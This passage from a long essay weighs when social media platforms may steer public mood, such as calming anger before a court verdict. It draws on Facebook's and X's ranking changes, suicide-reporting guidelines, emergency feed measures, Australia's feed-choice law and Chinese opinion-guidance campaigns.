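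Three weeks later, Zuckerberg said time spent on Facebook had fallen by about 50 million hours a day. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) linked the drop to the new emphasis on friends and family. But Stray quotes a call with investors in which the company attributed the drop, about 5% of time spent, to changes in video recommendations and other adjustments in the last quarter of 2017. Most or all of the drop therefore came before the January announcement.

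Internal documents later revealed a second motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually leave. Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with points. Before adjustments for how well people knew each other, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30.

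The new ranking slowed the fall in comments, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But arguments also produce comments, and Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading furthest, including one about white people that drew 16,000 comments. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, but Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder, and many users told the company in surveys that their feeds had got worse.

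Facebook had set out to improve well-being, then aimed for interactions that people called meaningful, and then rewarded the comments and clicks it could count. Before the documents became public, Stray had warned of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to change its meaning once it becomes a target. He also criticised Facebook for publishing neither an evaluation of the change nor any record of consulting users. A failure like this suggests that a company could lower an anger index without making anyone happier, though it doesn't refute welfarism.

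### The price of an angry reaction

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company reduced this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts and misinformation, but proposals to give them less weight failed that year. In 2020 Facebook cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

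Company researchers then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Activity may have held steady partly because people rarely used the angry face. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even when each angry reaction counted as much as five likes, all of them together carried only about 3% as much weight as the likes. They could still matter a great deal for a particular post about politics.

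Staff had debated whether anger deserved this treatment. One called it a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. The published findings cover what users saw and did, but don't show whether they felt less angry.

### The trial of posts "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook also tested a more direct approach, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) in the New York Times. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad for the world. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate this way and demoted them. Users saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said "the results were good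 except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

Days after the November 2020 presidential election, Zuckerberg also agreed to give more weight to the quality of news publishers, as election misinformation spread. Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

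### X and "unregretted user-seconds"

On 4 January 2025 Elon Musk, the owner of X, promised to change its algorithm to promote more informative and entertaining content. He wrote that "too much negativity is being pushed that technically grows user time", and that the goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds" (quoted in Social Media Today, 2025). Suppose a user spends 60 minutes on X and regrets 20 of them. If a calmer feed reduced this to 50 minutes, with 5 regretted, unregretted time would rise from 40 minutes to 45 even though total time fell. A company with this target could therefore accept less use for its users' benefit, but only if it can measure regret, and Musk's post offered no way to do so. Within days, Musk was using X to say that a British minister "deserves to be in prison", according to MediaPost's *Musk Pushes Positive, Entertaining Content In X Algorithm 'Tweak'*.

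In June 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that X felt more aggressive than ever and that its algorithm encouraged this. Elon Musk answered that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm". According to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said it should show posts that preserve long-term relationships instead of optimising only for consumption. Bier had also tested sliders and written instructions that let users adjust their feeds, but doubted that people could express their preferences this way. It was also unclear whether X should show news of an earthquake to a user who had opted out of news.

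The next month, Bier announced that the algorithm had been missing data on which users follow each other back. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, quotes Bier explaining that people saw fewer friends in their replies, which came to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". X began boosting posts between mutual followers. Bier gave no figures, so the effect on the tone of replies is Bier's own assessment. If Bier is right, the missing data made X more hostile without anyone choosing that, which supports the welfarists' point about unexamined defaults.

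Complaints continued after the fix. In August, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported new research on the same problem.

### When well-being costs use

These companies sometimes accepted a drop in use. According to a YouTube executive quoted by Stray, YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents". Watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and then grown. Facebook presented its 5% fall in time spent to investors as an improvement.

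They were less willing to give up the kinds of use they thought the business depended on. Facebook gave up minutes of video when it was worried about comments, and it weakened the "bad for the world" model when sessions fell. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed it for civic and health posts, which reduced false content. In a memo on Zuckerberg's response to extending the removal, Stepanov wrote that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was a measure Facebook had introduced in the name of well-being, and it had become a reason to reject a change meant to improve the feed. An undated internal Facebook plan for testing similar changes in at-risk countries also listed MSI and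 sessions as "core growth metrics".

Under such a policy, users get only the improvements that cost the company little or nothing. Short tests make this worse because they can miss returns that take longer to appear. If YouTube had judged its change after three weeks, it might have reversed a decision that later paid for itself.

The evidence comes from interested parties. YouTube's executive was telling a success story, and many of the Facebook documents record the frustrations of staff whose proposals had failed. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. Still, the summary of the "bad for the world" trial plainly states the reason for weakening it.

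Welfarists can reply that time spent is a poor measure of benefit. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which most of a sample of American college students wished social media platforms did not exist, but used them because others did. If so, people can spend hours on a feed and end up worse off, and a company paid by advertisers has little reason to find out whether they do. A welfarist therefore has good reason to want someone outside the company to choose the target, or at least to check the results.

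### What the platform may do on the eve of the verdict

Welfarism rules out none of the five options in principle, and it gives staying silent no special standing.

A welfarist would decide whether to publish based on how people will react, probably publishing the forecast if that calmed people and withholding it from the excitable public described earlier. Supporters of the forecast-only view forbid such case-by-case choices. Welfarists must also count the harm these choices cause, because once people learn that the platform withholds alarming forecasts, they will be alarmed when it publishes nothing.

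A private warning is acceptable if the recipient is likely to use it well.

This view differs most clearly from the previous one on reordering the feed. It allows the platform to move accurate explanations up and enraging posts down, provided the platform expects this to leave people better off over the following months, not just calmer the next day. The same reasoning could sometimes justify making people angrier, for example if a corrupt ruling would otherwise go unchallenged.

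A chatbot may write to users unprompted to inform or comfort them. It should not lie about the ruling, even to calm someone down. Layard accepts that nobody can calculate the consequences of every action, so he wants people to follow rules such as honesty routinely.

Stray's version is stricter because it requires the company to involve the people affected before acting for their benefit. The platform could reorder the feed tomorrow only under a rule it had already worked out with its users, and it would then have to check how the change affected them. Stray warns that measured polarization may fall only because minority voices have gone silent, and the platform would have to rule out the same explanation for a falling anger index.

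## The view that they may act only against serious harm or with permission

Many people reject a total ban on steering public mood but don't want platforms to decide what is good for everyone's mood. They hold one of two views. On the emergency view, a platform may shift public mood only to prevent grave harm, such as deaths, but may do so without people's consent. On the permission view, a platform may shift the mood only of people who have chosen this, even if nobody is in danger. For example, a user may want a calmer feed because it is more pleasant.

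### How newspapers report suicide

The best precedent for the emergency view comes from research on suicide reporting. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that US suicides rose after front-page newspaper stories about a suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whom some readers were said to have imitated. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled later studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear effect.

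In 1987 Austrian experts asked newspapers to stop covering suicides on the Vienna subway so dramatically. Suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% within six months. Counts from one city can fall for other reasons, but a later study of the whole country estimated that the guidelines prevented about 81 suicides a year, with a plausible range of 13 to 149. In similar guidelines, the World Health Organization now asks journalists to avoid sensational headlines and descriptions of the method and to tell readers where to find help, though editors can still report the death.

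Some stories seem to protect people from suicide. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that Austrian suicide rates tended to fall after press reports about people who had considered suicide and coped without attempting it. They called this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way out. A 2022 review of randomised trials found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people, by about 0.22 SD.

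Suppose a famous singer dies by suicide, and the platform's 100 million users have a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, about the same as the United States. About 1,070 of them would normally die by suicide in any four weeks, so a 13% rise would mean about 140 extra deaths. If demoting posts that describe the method prevented a tenth of those extra deaths, it would save about 14 lives. The platform can't make a similar estimate of the harm it would prevent by acting on an anger index of 44.

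### Emergency settings for a feed

Facebook's staff called a set of emergency changes to the feed "break glass" measures. The company had used such tools in countries at risk of violence, including Sri Lanka and Myanmar, before preparing them for the 2020 US election. They included slowing the spread of viral posts, giving extra weight to the quality of news publishers, and demoting posts that might be inflammatory even when Facebook was less sure than usual that they broke its rules. Facebook lifted many of the measures after the election and restored some on 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the Capitol.

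In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues counted 63 such changes around the election and estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by roughly a quarter. They compared periods before and after the changes, but the news was changing too, which may account for some of the drop. They measured only what users saw, so their result can't show whether anyone felt calmer or whether the changes prevented any violence.

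A measure like this can also silence people who have done nothing wrong. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, began hiding potentially hostile comments more readily. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta lowered how likely a comment had to be to break the rules before its software hid it, from 80% to 40% for much of the Middle East and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, found that lower thresholds had made wrongful removals more likely. Two months after the attack, Meta still had not restored the old thresholds.

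Suppose that on the night of the verdict 2,000 posts on the platform call for violence. A strict filter demotes 1,250 posts, 1,000 of which call for violence. A looser filter demotes 4,000, 1,600 of which do. The looser filter catches 600 more dangerous posts but also demotes 2,150 more harmless ones, many of them probably from people who are angry about the ruling for good reason.

### Answering a public's fears

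During the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO used software to sort public posts by topic and find questions that were spreading quickly. Public health workers call this social listening. They look for "information voids", topics on which many people have questions but there is little reliable information. If people in one region start asking whether a vaccine causes infertility, health officials can publish an answer and brief local doctors before a rumour spreads. This may calm people, but it does so by giving them reasons, and they know who is speaking.

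Deferring to an authority can still go wrong if the authority is mistaken. In March 2020 the WHO posted on Twitter that Covid-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A platform that had demoted posts contradicting the WHO would have made its users calmer but less safe.

### What the platform would have to show

Six conditions follow from these cases:

- The platform names the harm it expects, such as deaths or attacks on a particular building.
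- It has evidence that the measure reduces this harm.
- It uses the least intrusive measure that would work.
- The measure ends on a fixed date.
- The platform publishes a log of what it changed, when and why.
- People outside the company review the decision and can reverse it.

The Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drew up in 1984, set similar conditions for governments. They would let a state limit certain rights only for a legitimate aim, in response to a pressing need and by the least restrictive means, and would require the state to justify the limit.

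The forecast of 44 fails the first condition, because anger alone is not a grave harm and most surges of anger pass without violence. If users began sharing the judge's home address and planning to burn down the courthouse, the platform could demote those posts for 48 hours, record the decision and ask outsiders to review it. It would have no reason to demote a furious post about the ruling. The index might still reach 44, but that would not matter, because the platform's aim would be to protect the judge and the courthouse. The emergency view therefore permits much less steering of mood than it first seems to, because changing how everyone feels is rarely the least intrusive measure when a platform can target the dangerous act itself.

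Evidence is the hardest condition to meet. Riots are rare, so the platform can't easily learn which measures prevent them, and a proper trial would leave some places without a measure that might save lives. Supporters can accept weaker evidence for a small change, such as adding a helpline number to posts, than for a large one.

### Who declares the emergency

Critics object that those who declare emergencies often gain from doing so. A platform benefits from a calm public because advertisers dislike angry feeds, and a government benefits when an unpopular verdict doesn't lead to protests. Either could call ordinary protest a threat to public safety.

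The same argument arose over Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) quotes the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calling it "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador said that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Whatever the merits of this law, the ambassador's point is a good reason to insist on a named harm. A company that can be fined for doing too little, but not for doing too much, will tend to declare too many emergencies. The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers* (2026) reports that the minister behind the bill reduced her own powers under it during drafting.

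Supporters of the emergency view reply that interested parties should not control the declaration of an emergency. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer, proposed one way to ensure this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which was about terrorism. A government could act at once, but its powers would lapse unless a majority of the legislature soon approved them. Each two-month extension would then need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A platform could copy this with an outside panel of ten people. Six votes would keep a measure in place for a second day, seven for a third and eight for any day after that. The company would then find it hard to prolong an emergency without the agreement of panel members who distrust it.

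The reply is less convincing if the company chooses the panel or controls the evidence it sees. Companies may also have a motive to avoid declaring emergencies. Facebook weakened its "bad for the world" model because people opened the app less often, and emergency measures can have the same effect. A company might declare too few emergencies where it earns little money and too many where governments can punish it, so the panel should also be able to ask why the platform has not acted.

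### Feeds that people set for themselves

On the permission view, steering someone's mood is acceptable when that person asks for it, as someone might put on cheerful music after a bad day. Instagram already gives users some control by letting them pick topics to see more or less of, and in June 2026 its head, Adam Mosseri, showed ways to make this easier to find, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

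*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tests a more ambitious design, in which users rank posts by what they value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified 19 basic human values, such as caring, equality, tradition and novelty. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's total was the weighted sum of its scores.

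Suppose a user gives caring and equality a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of −1. A furious post about the verdict scores 5 for equality and 4 for novelty, for a total of 1. A calm explanation scores 2 for caring and 1 for equality, for a total of 3, so it ranks first. If the user stops penalising novelty, the furious post's total rises to 5 and it ranks first instead. The design therefore doesn't favour calm posts, and a user who cares about injustice can ask to see more posts about it.

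The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the results in their own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 Americans compared X's usual ranking with one based on a value they held strongly, and picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves using sliders. Those who changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several, 61.5%. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, 61.5% means they recognised it in only about 23% of trials. This weakens the case for treating a slider setting as informed permission.

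There is better evidence that the slider settings reflected users' values. Among the 47 participants who could change all 19 sliders, about 94% chose weights that correlated positively with their answers to a separate values questionnaire, although the average correlation was moderate, at 0.39. The order of posts in their feeds barely correlated with X's own ranking (0.06). The researchers conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect what users want to see, but shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. Every post came from X's "For You" feed, so X's algorithm had already chosen which posts the sliders could reorder. The experiments didn't measure whether participants felt better.

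Most people don't want to tune 19 sliders, and some participants found the choice overwhelming. Users could instead pick an independent ranking service, such as one run by a newspaper, a church or a charity. In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed opening large platforms to such services, which they called "middleware". Bluesky already allows this, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help people build feeds for it. A service that reads a user's feed may also see private posts by friends who never agreed to share them with it, a problem the lawyer Daphne Keller raised about middleware in 2021.

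### Australia's choice of feeds

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft of the Digital Duty of Care law for consultation. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) said platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows posts an algorithm recommends or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." European law already gives people a similar right, but platforms there don't have to tell users about it, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*.

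Two days later, Mosseri told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that users become much less satisfied. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replied that lower engagement is exactly what the bill's authors want. That doesn't address Mosseri's point about satisfaction. If users are also less satisfied, the choice may not serve them well, though Mosseri has an obvious interest in saying they are. Mosseri also warned that brands and publishers, which post a lot, would fill a chronological feed. Constantin accepts this but blames Instagram's ranked feed for their habit of posting so much.

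The dispute is partly about what counts as a preference. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage with them less. The companies treat use as better evidence of what people want. Supporters of the permission view put more weight on what people choose when they stop to think, because someone can scroll for an hour and regret it.

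Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, object that no platform can switch its algorithms off, since even a chronological feed needs rules about what to include and in what order. They also think choosing between two feeds the platform designed gives people little control. They would rather let users name the sources they value most or change the ranking's goal.

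Parliament passed the law on 25 November. The government has announced a 12-month transition and still has to decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026).

Choosing either recommended posts or friends' posts would not give the invented platform permission to calm anyone. A user who accepts recommended posts has agreed to see what the platform predicts will interest them, not to be calmed. A user who chooses friends' posts will see whatever those friends write about the verdict. Permission to steer mood would have to be more specific, such as turning on a setting that reads "show me fewer enraging posts after major news". It should also be easy to withdraw, but a user who turned the setting on during a quiet week may want it off on the night of the verdict,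 when they are angry and think everyone should be. Under the permission view, the platform has to respect the later choice unless the user asked in advance for a delay before the setting turns off.

### When one person's calm reaches another

Supporters of the forecast-only view object that calmer feeds also affect people who never agreed to them. The size of this effect depends on how easily emotions spread.

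Suppose 70 million of the platform's 100 million users choose a feed that lowers their own anger by 2 points. Suppose also that everyone's anger moves by a tenth of the average change across the platform, m. Then m = −1.4 + 0.1m, so m is about −1.56. The 30 million who didn't choose the feed become about 0.16 points calmer without having agreed to it. If everyone's anger moved by half the average change instead, m would be −2.8 and they would become 1.4 points calmer.

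A strict reading of consent would forbid the setting in either case, but it would also forbid much of ordinary life. Someone who takes up running or stops reading the news may become better company, and they don't need permission from the friends this affects. Supporters of the permission view can say that people need to consent to what others aim at them, but not to the side effects of a stranger's choice about the stranger's own feed. The angry author of a demoted post has no right to be read by that stranger, who could have muted them anyway.

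This reply works only if the platform really leaves the choice to users. If it turns the calm setting on by default, advertises the setting the evening before the verdict and predicts that the whole index will fall, it is using some users to steer the rest. The platform could avoid this by offering the setting all year and ignoring the forecast when deciding how to promote it.

The reply also applies to spillovers that no one would consider helpful. Some users will choose feeds that make them angrier, and their posts will make other people angrier too. Anyone who thinks it is acceptable for calm to spread from freely chosen feeds must also accept the spread of anger, at least until it threatens grave harm. At that point, many people will want to add the emergency view.

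### Can a vote give permission?

If individual consent can't cover everyone affected, a collective decision might. Facebook once let users vote on its policies and promised to treat a result as binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% opposed a set of changes that included ending the voting system. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required roughly 300 million votes, and the company adopted the changes.

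A citizens' assembly avoids the problem of turnout by choosing people at random, giving them time and expert advice, and asking them to decide. Technology governance researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed such assemblies for platforms in 2021. The next year Meta brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality, but kept the final decision for itself. An assembly on public mood might choose bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on opposing sides value. If 60% of a random group of 150 supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so a majority of the public would probably agree after the same discussion.

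Knowing what a majority would accept isn't the same as having each person's consent, but democracies often act without unanimous consent. A town may vote to add fluoride to its water, and residents who voted against it still drink the water. Supporters of such votes usually argue that everyone had a say, that the town can't easily treat each house differently, and that a later vote can reverse the decision.

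These arguments are weaker for a feed. A platform can rank posts differently for each user, so a majority doesn't need to impose its choice on the people who lost the vote. The only effects the platform can't keep separate are those that reach people through other users' posts. A vote could therefore plausibly authorise, at most, a default that anyone can leave and mild spillovers of this kind. The decision may also be harder to reverse than it sounds, because steering could change how voters feel about being steered. An assembly could reduce this risk by setting an end date and switching the measure off for some time before the next vote.

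A vote of users also leaves out everyone else. The judge, the defendant and the people living near the courthouse may never have joined the platform.

### What each view allows before the verdict

Suppose no specific threat has appeared by the evening before the verdict, and some users have asked for fewer enraging posts after major news.

| Option | Emergency view | Permission view |
|---|---|---|
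| Stay silent | Allowed, because nobody has identified a grave harm | Allowed, while users' chosen settings keep working |
| Publish the forecast | Allowed, unless publishing it would itself probably cause grave harm | Allowed if the aim is to inform, and users can choose not to see it |
| Warn an outside body | Allowed only once there is a specific threat | Allowed for overall figures, but users' permission doesn't cover passing on their personal data |
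| Reorder the feed | Not allowed for anger alone | Allowed only for users who asked for it |
| Have a chatbot write to people | Not allowed, except to give safety information to people in danger | Allowed only for users who signed up for such messages |

If someone then posts the judge's address with a call to attack, the platform may, under the emergency view, demote the post for everyone, including users who have refused any change to their feeds. The permission view has no rule of its own for this. Its supporters can say that removing a threat is ordinary moderation and has nothing to do with mood, which is probably true of this post. That would be harder to argue about a thousand furious posts that threaten nobody but together draw a crowd to the courthouse.

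## The view that steadying the public mood is a task of government

Some governments treat the public mood much as they treat drinking water or the currency, as something everyone depends on and no single person can look after. On this view, the state should decide whether to calm 100 million people, because it is responsible for public order and health, and the platform should follow its instructions.

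Panic is the strongest case for this view. Suppose 1,000 households each need one bag of rice a week, and the local shop stocks 1,000 bags. If 300 frightened households buy three bags each, only 100 remain for the other 700. Even a calm household that sees this coming should join the rush, so individual good sense doesn't stop the panic. Someone with authority over the whole town might stop it by rationing rice or convincing people that supplies will last. Hatred and despair are similar, since one person who refuses to join a mob does little to protect its victims.

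In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States to end a run on them. The evening before the first banks reopened, he explained on the radio how banking worked and told listeners that their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Within two weeks Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. Roosevelt was openly trying to change how people felt, but he also gave them a good reason to feel differently, because a new law let the Federal Reserve supply the reopened banks with the currency they needed.

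### What Chinese officials mean by guidance

China's government makes this case most fully. *网络生态治理，何以具有特殊重要性* (2026), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, describes a healthy online environment as a "public product". It says the state should stop harms such as fraud, the exposure of people's private details and the sale of fake health cures to the elderly. It also blames online "emotional incitement" for unrest in the Middle East and North Africa and for street riots in the West.

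The welfare of the public and the security of the Party are hard to separate in these texts. Zhuang Rongwen (2026), in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, writes that the online environment affects people's thinking and mental state. Zhuang heads the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. In the same article, he repeats a warning by China's leader, Xi Jinping, that the Party cannot hold power for long unless it masters the internet. A government can have a good reason to prevent panic and also benefit from preventing criticism, and the Chinese texts offer no test for telling the two apart.

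"Public opinion guidance" is the official name for everything the Party does to influence public opinion, from controlling newspapers to deleting posts and writing its own. "Positive energy" is uplifting content that supports the Party's aims. Zhuang called for more of it in a 2018 essay, translated as DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online*. In November 2025 Xi told the Party's leaders that platforms should become "disseminators of positive energy". According to CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, a translation of the official summary, he also wanted to foster an online mindset of "self-respect, confidence, rationality, calmness, and positivity". This is an explicit target for the mood of China's internet users, who numbered 1.125 billion at the end of that year.

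Chinese universities teach students both to measure public opinion and to shift it. Hao's (2026) textbook on online public opinion, *网络舆情分析与管理*, covers sentiment analysis in its methods section, then uses case studies to teach how to guide opinion. In *网络极端情绪表达和传播的文化差异*, Lu, Wang and Chen (2024) propose research on extreme emotions online and hope it will help government departments regulate the public's state of mind. Western psychologists rarely state this aim so plainly, though some have worked towards it.

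### The campaign against negative emotions

On 22 September 2025, China's cyberspace regulator announced a two-month campaign against the malicious incitement of negative emotions. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* lists what officials would look for in posts, comments, rankings and recommendations. Moderators anywhere would recognise much of the list, including forged government announcements, invented disasters, footage of animal abuse and published private details. But the regulator also objected to claims that "hard work is useless" or "education is useless", and to memes in which people mock themselves or wallow in gloom.

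Officials cannot check the claim that hard work is useless as they would a report of a flood, because its truth depends on whose work it is. For an unemployed graduate, it may fairly describe the past two years. Simon Sihang Luo, a political scientist quoted in NTU's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* (2025), said young Chinese people must face the fact that they will very likely be worse off than their parents. If Luo is right, some of their pessimism is apt in Srinivasan's sense, and hiding it does nothing about the cause. Shijie Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, argues that the regulator had recast frustration over jobs, relations between men and women, and social anxiety as a threat to national security. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) lists family trauma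 and mockery of "bizarre bosses" among the topics flagged as negative.

Officials can answer that they were targeting malicious incitement, not sadness. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asks how anyone can tell the difference. He argues that vague rules work through fear, because a platform unsure what is banned will delete more than it has to. The notice makes this worse by also covering "excessive" gloom, and nobody has said how much is excessive.

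In December 2026 Zhuang reported that from 2021 to 2025 the regulator ran more than 60 such campaigns, removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and acted against 170 million accounts, according to the translation in Cowhig's *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026). These totals cover far more than efforts to steady the public mood. China Daily's *Safety campaign stems improper online activity* (2026) describes a campaign in the summer of 2026 that penalised 7,200 livestream rooms for offences such as vulgarity and enticing children to send tips.

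The totals are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. At a 2022 briefing reported in 21ST's *昨天,这个话题在热搜上"爆"了* (2022), the regulator said it had dealt with 1.34 billion accounts in 2021 alone, nearly eight times the later total for all five years. Officials may have changed what they count as action against an account. Until they explain the difference, the figures are evidence only that the operation is very large.

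### Software that looks for tension

Translators at Georgetown University, introducing Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, note that Xi appears to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. *Китай готов к рывку в расслаблении напряженностей* (June 2026), a short item in the Russian newspaper Аргументы Недели, described one form that help might take. Crediting the New York Times, it said that Chinese AI would detect social tension from unusual gatherings, surges in internet traffic and keywords in searches and messages, and suggest solutions to officials.

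The Russian item probably draws on Barnes (2026), *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, published in the New York Times three days earlier. Its headline is about predicting individual troublemakers, and its summary describes new research on a Chinese company that struggled to build the technology. That research appears to be Benson and Goldstein (2026), *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. They studied leaked files from Geedge Networks, a company that makes censorship equipment, and found researchers trying to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles that would predict what "harmful" individuals might do next. The company was short of advanced chips, and Benson and Goldstein say it is unclear what the system can do now. They do not describe software that advises officials on how to resolve tension, a claim found only in the Russian item.

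Patents give better evidence of what Chinese institutions would like to build. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a police academy's design for spotting crowds that could become "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. It also describes a Shenzhen company's plan to search social media for "negative sentiment". A law university in Chongqing designed a system to assess people who petition the government to right a wrong. It would monitor their faces and voices when they met officials, and rate them high-risk if they had posted more than three inflammatory comments in a month, had gone a year without a steady job or had not left home for a week.

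The patents only propose these systems, and it is unclear how many will ever run. But the systems would mostly use forecasts of people's feelings to send police to them, without addressing what made them angry. A petitioner whose land an official stole might meet every condition for apt anger and be classed as high-risk for the same reasons.

### Cheerful posts from the tax office

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in southern China. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts that people had sent to the office as proof that they had done their assignments. More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau and the district court, had produced over 99% of the posts. People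 called the supposed writers the "50c party" because of a rumour that the government paid ordinary citizens 50 Chinese cents per post, but the researchers found no sign that anyone was paid by the post.

King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued or that taunted foreign countries. Like journalists and other scholars, they had assumed that these writers argued with the government's critics. About 80% of the whole collection was cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, patriotic slogans and general encouragement. The posts came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the office sent round an email about them at 5:30 in the afternoon, and by eight it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

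To find similar accounts elsewhere, the researchers looked for those with ten or fewer followers that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. In 100 randomly chosen counties, 64% of the posts from such accounts were cheerleading and only 4% were arguments. As a check, the researchers messaged account holders, praised their comments and asked whether they had any experience of opinion guidance. Among suspected government writers, 59% said yes, close to the 57% among writers exposed by the leak. Only 19% of other users did. Only about 6.5% of people replied, but the match suggests that the method mostly found the right accounts.

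The national estimate takes more guesswork and depends on one district, Zhanggong, being typical. The leak covered 202 of the district's 1,031 such accounts, so King and colleagues multiplied one year's 30,215 leaked posts by 1,031/202 and got about 154,000, or 0.53 for each internet user in the district. They scaled this up to the province and then to China's 618 million internet users, which gave 448 million posts in 2013. But they put the province's internet users at about 20 million in one step and 14.7 million in the next. With the same figure in both steps, the total would be about 328 million.

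King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people, since arguing about a subject prolongs the discussion and changing the subject may end it. The timing supports this, though officials could also have written slogans simply because they are easy to write. The researchers could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

Posts like these would distort a mood index. Suppose the invented platform's index were the average anger score of all posts, and 10 million posts on the day of the verdict averaged 44. Adding a million fabricated posts that scored 0 would lower the index to 40 without calming anyone.

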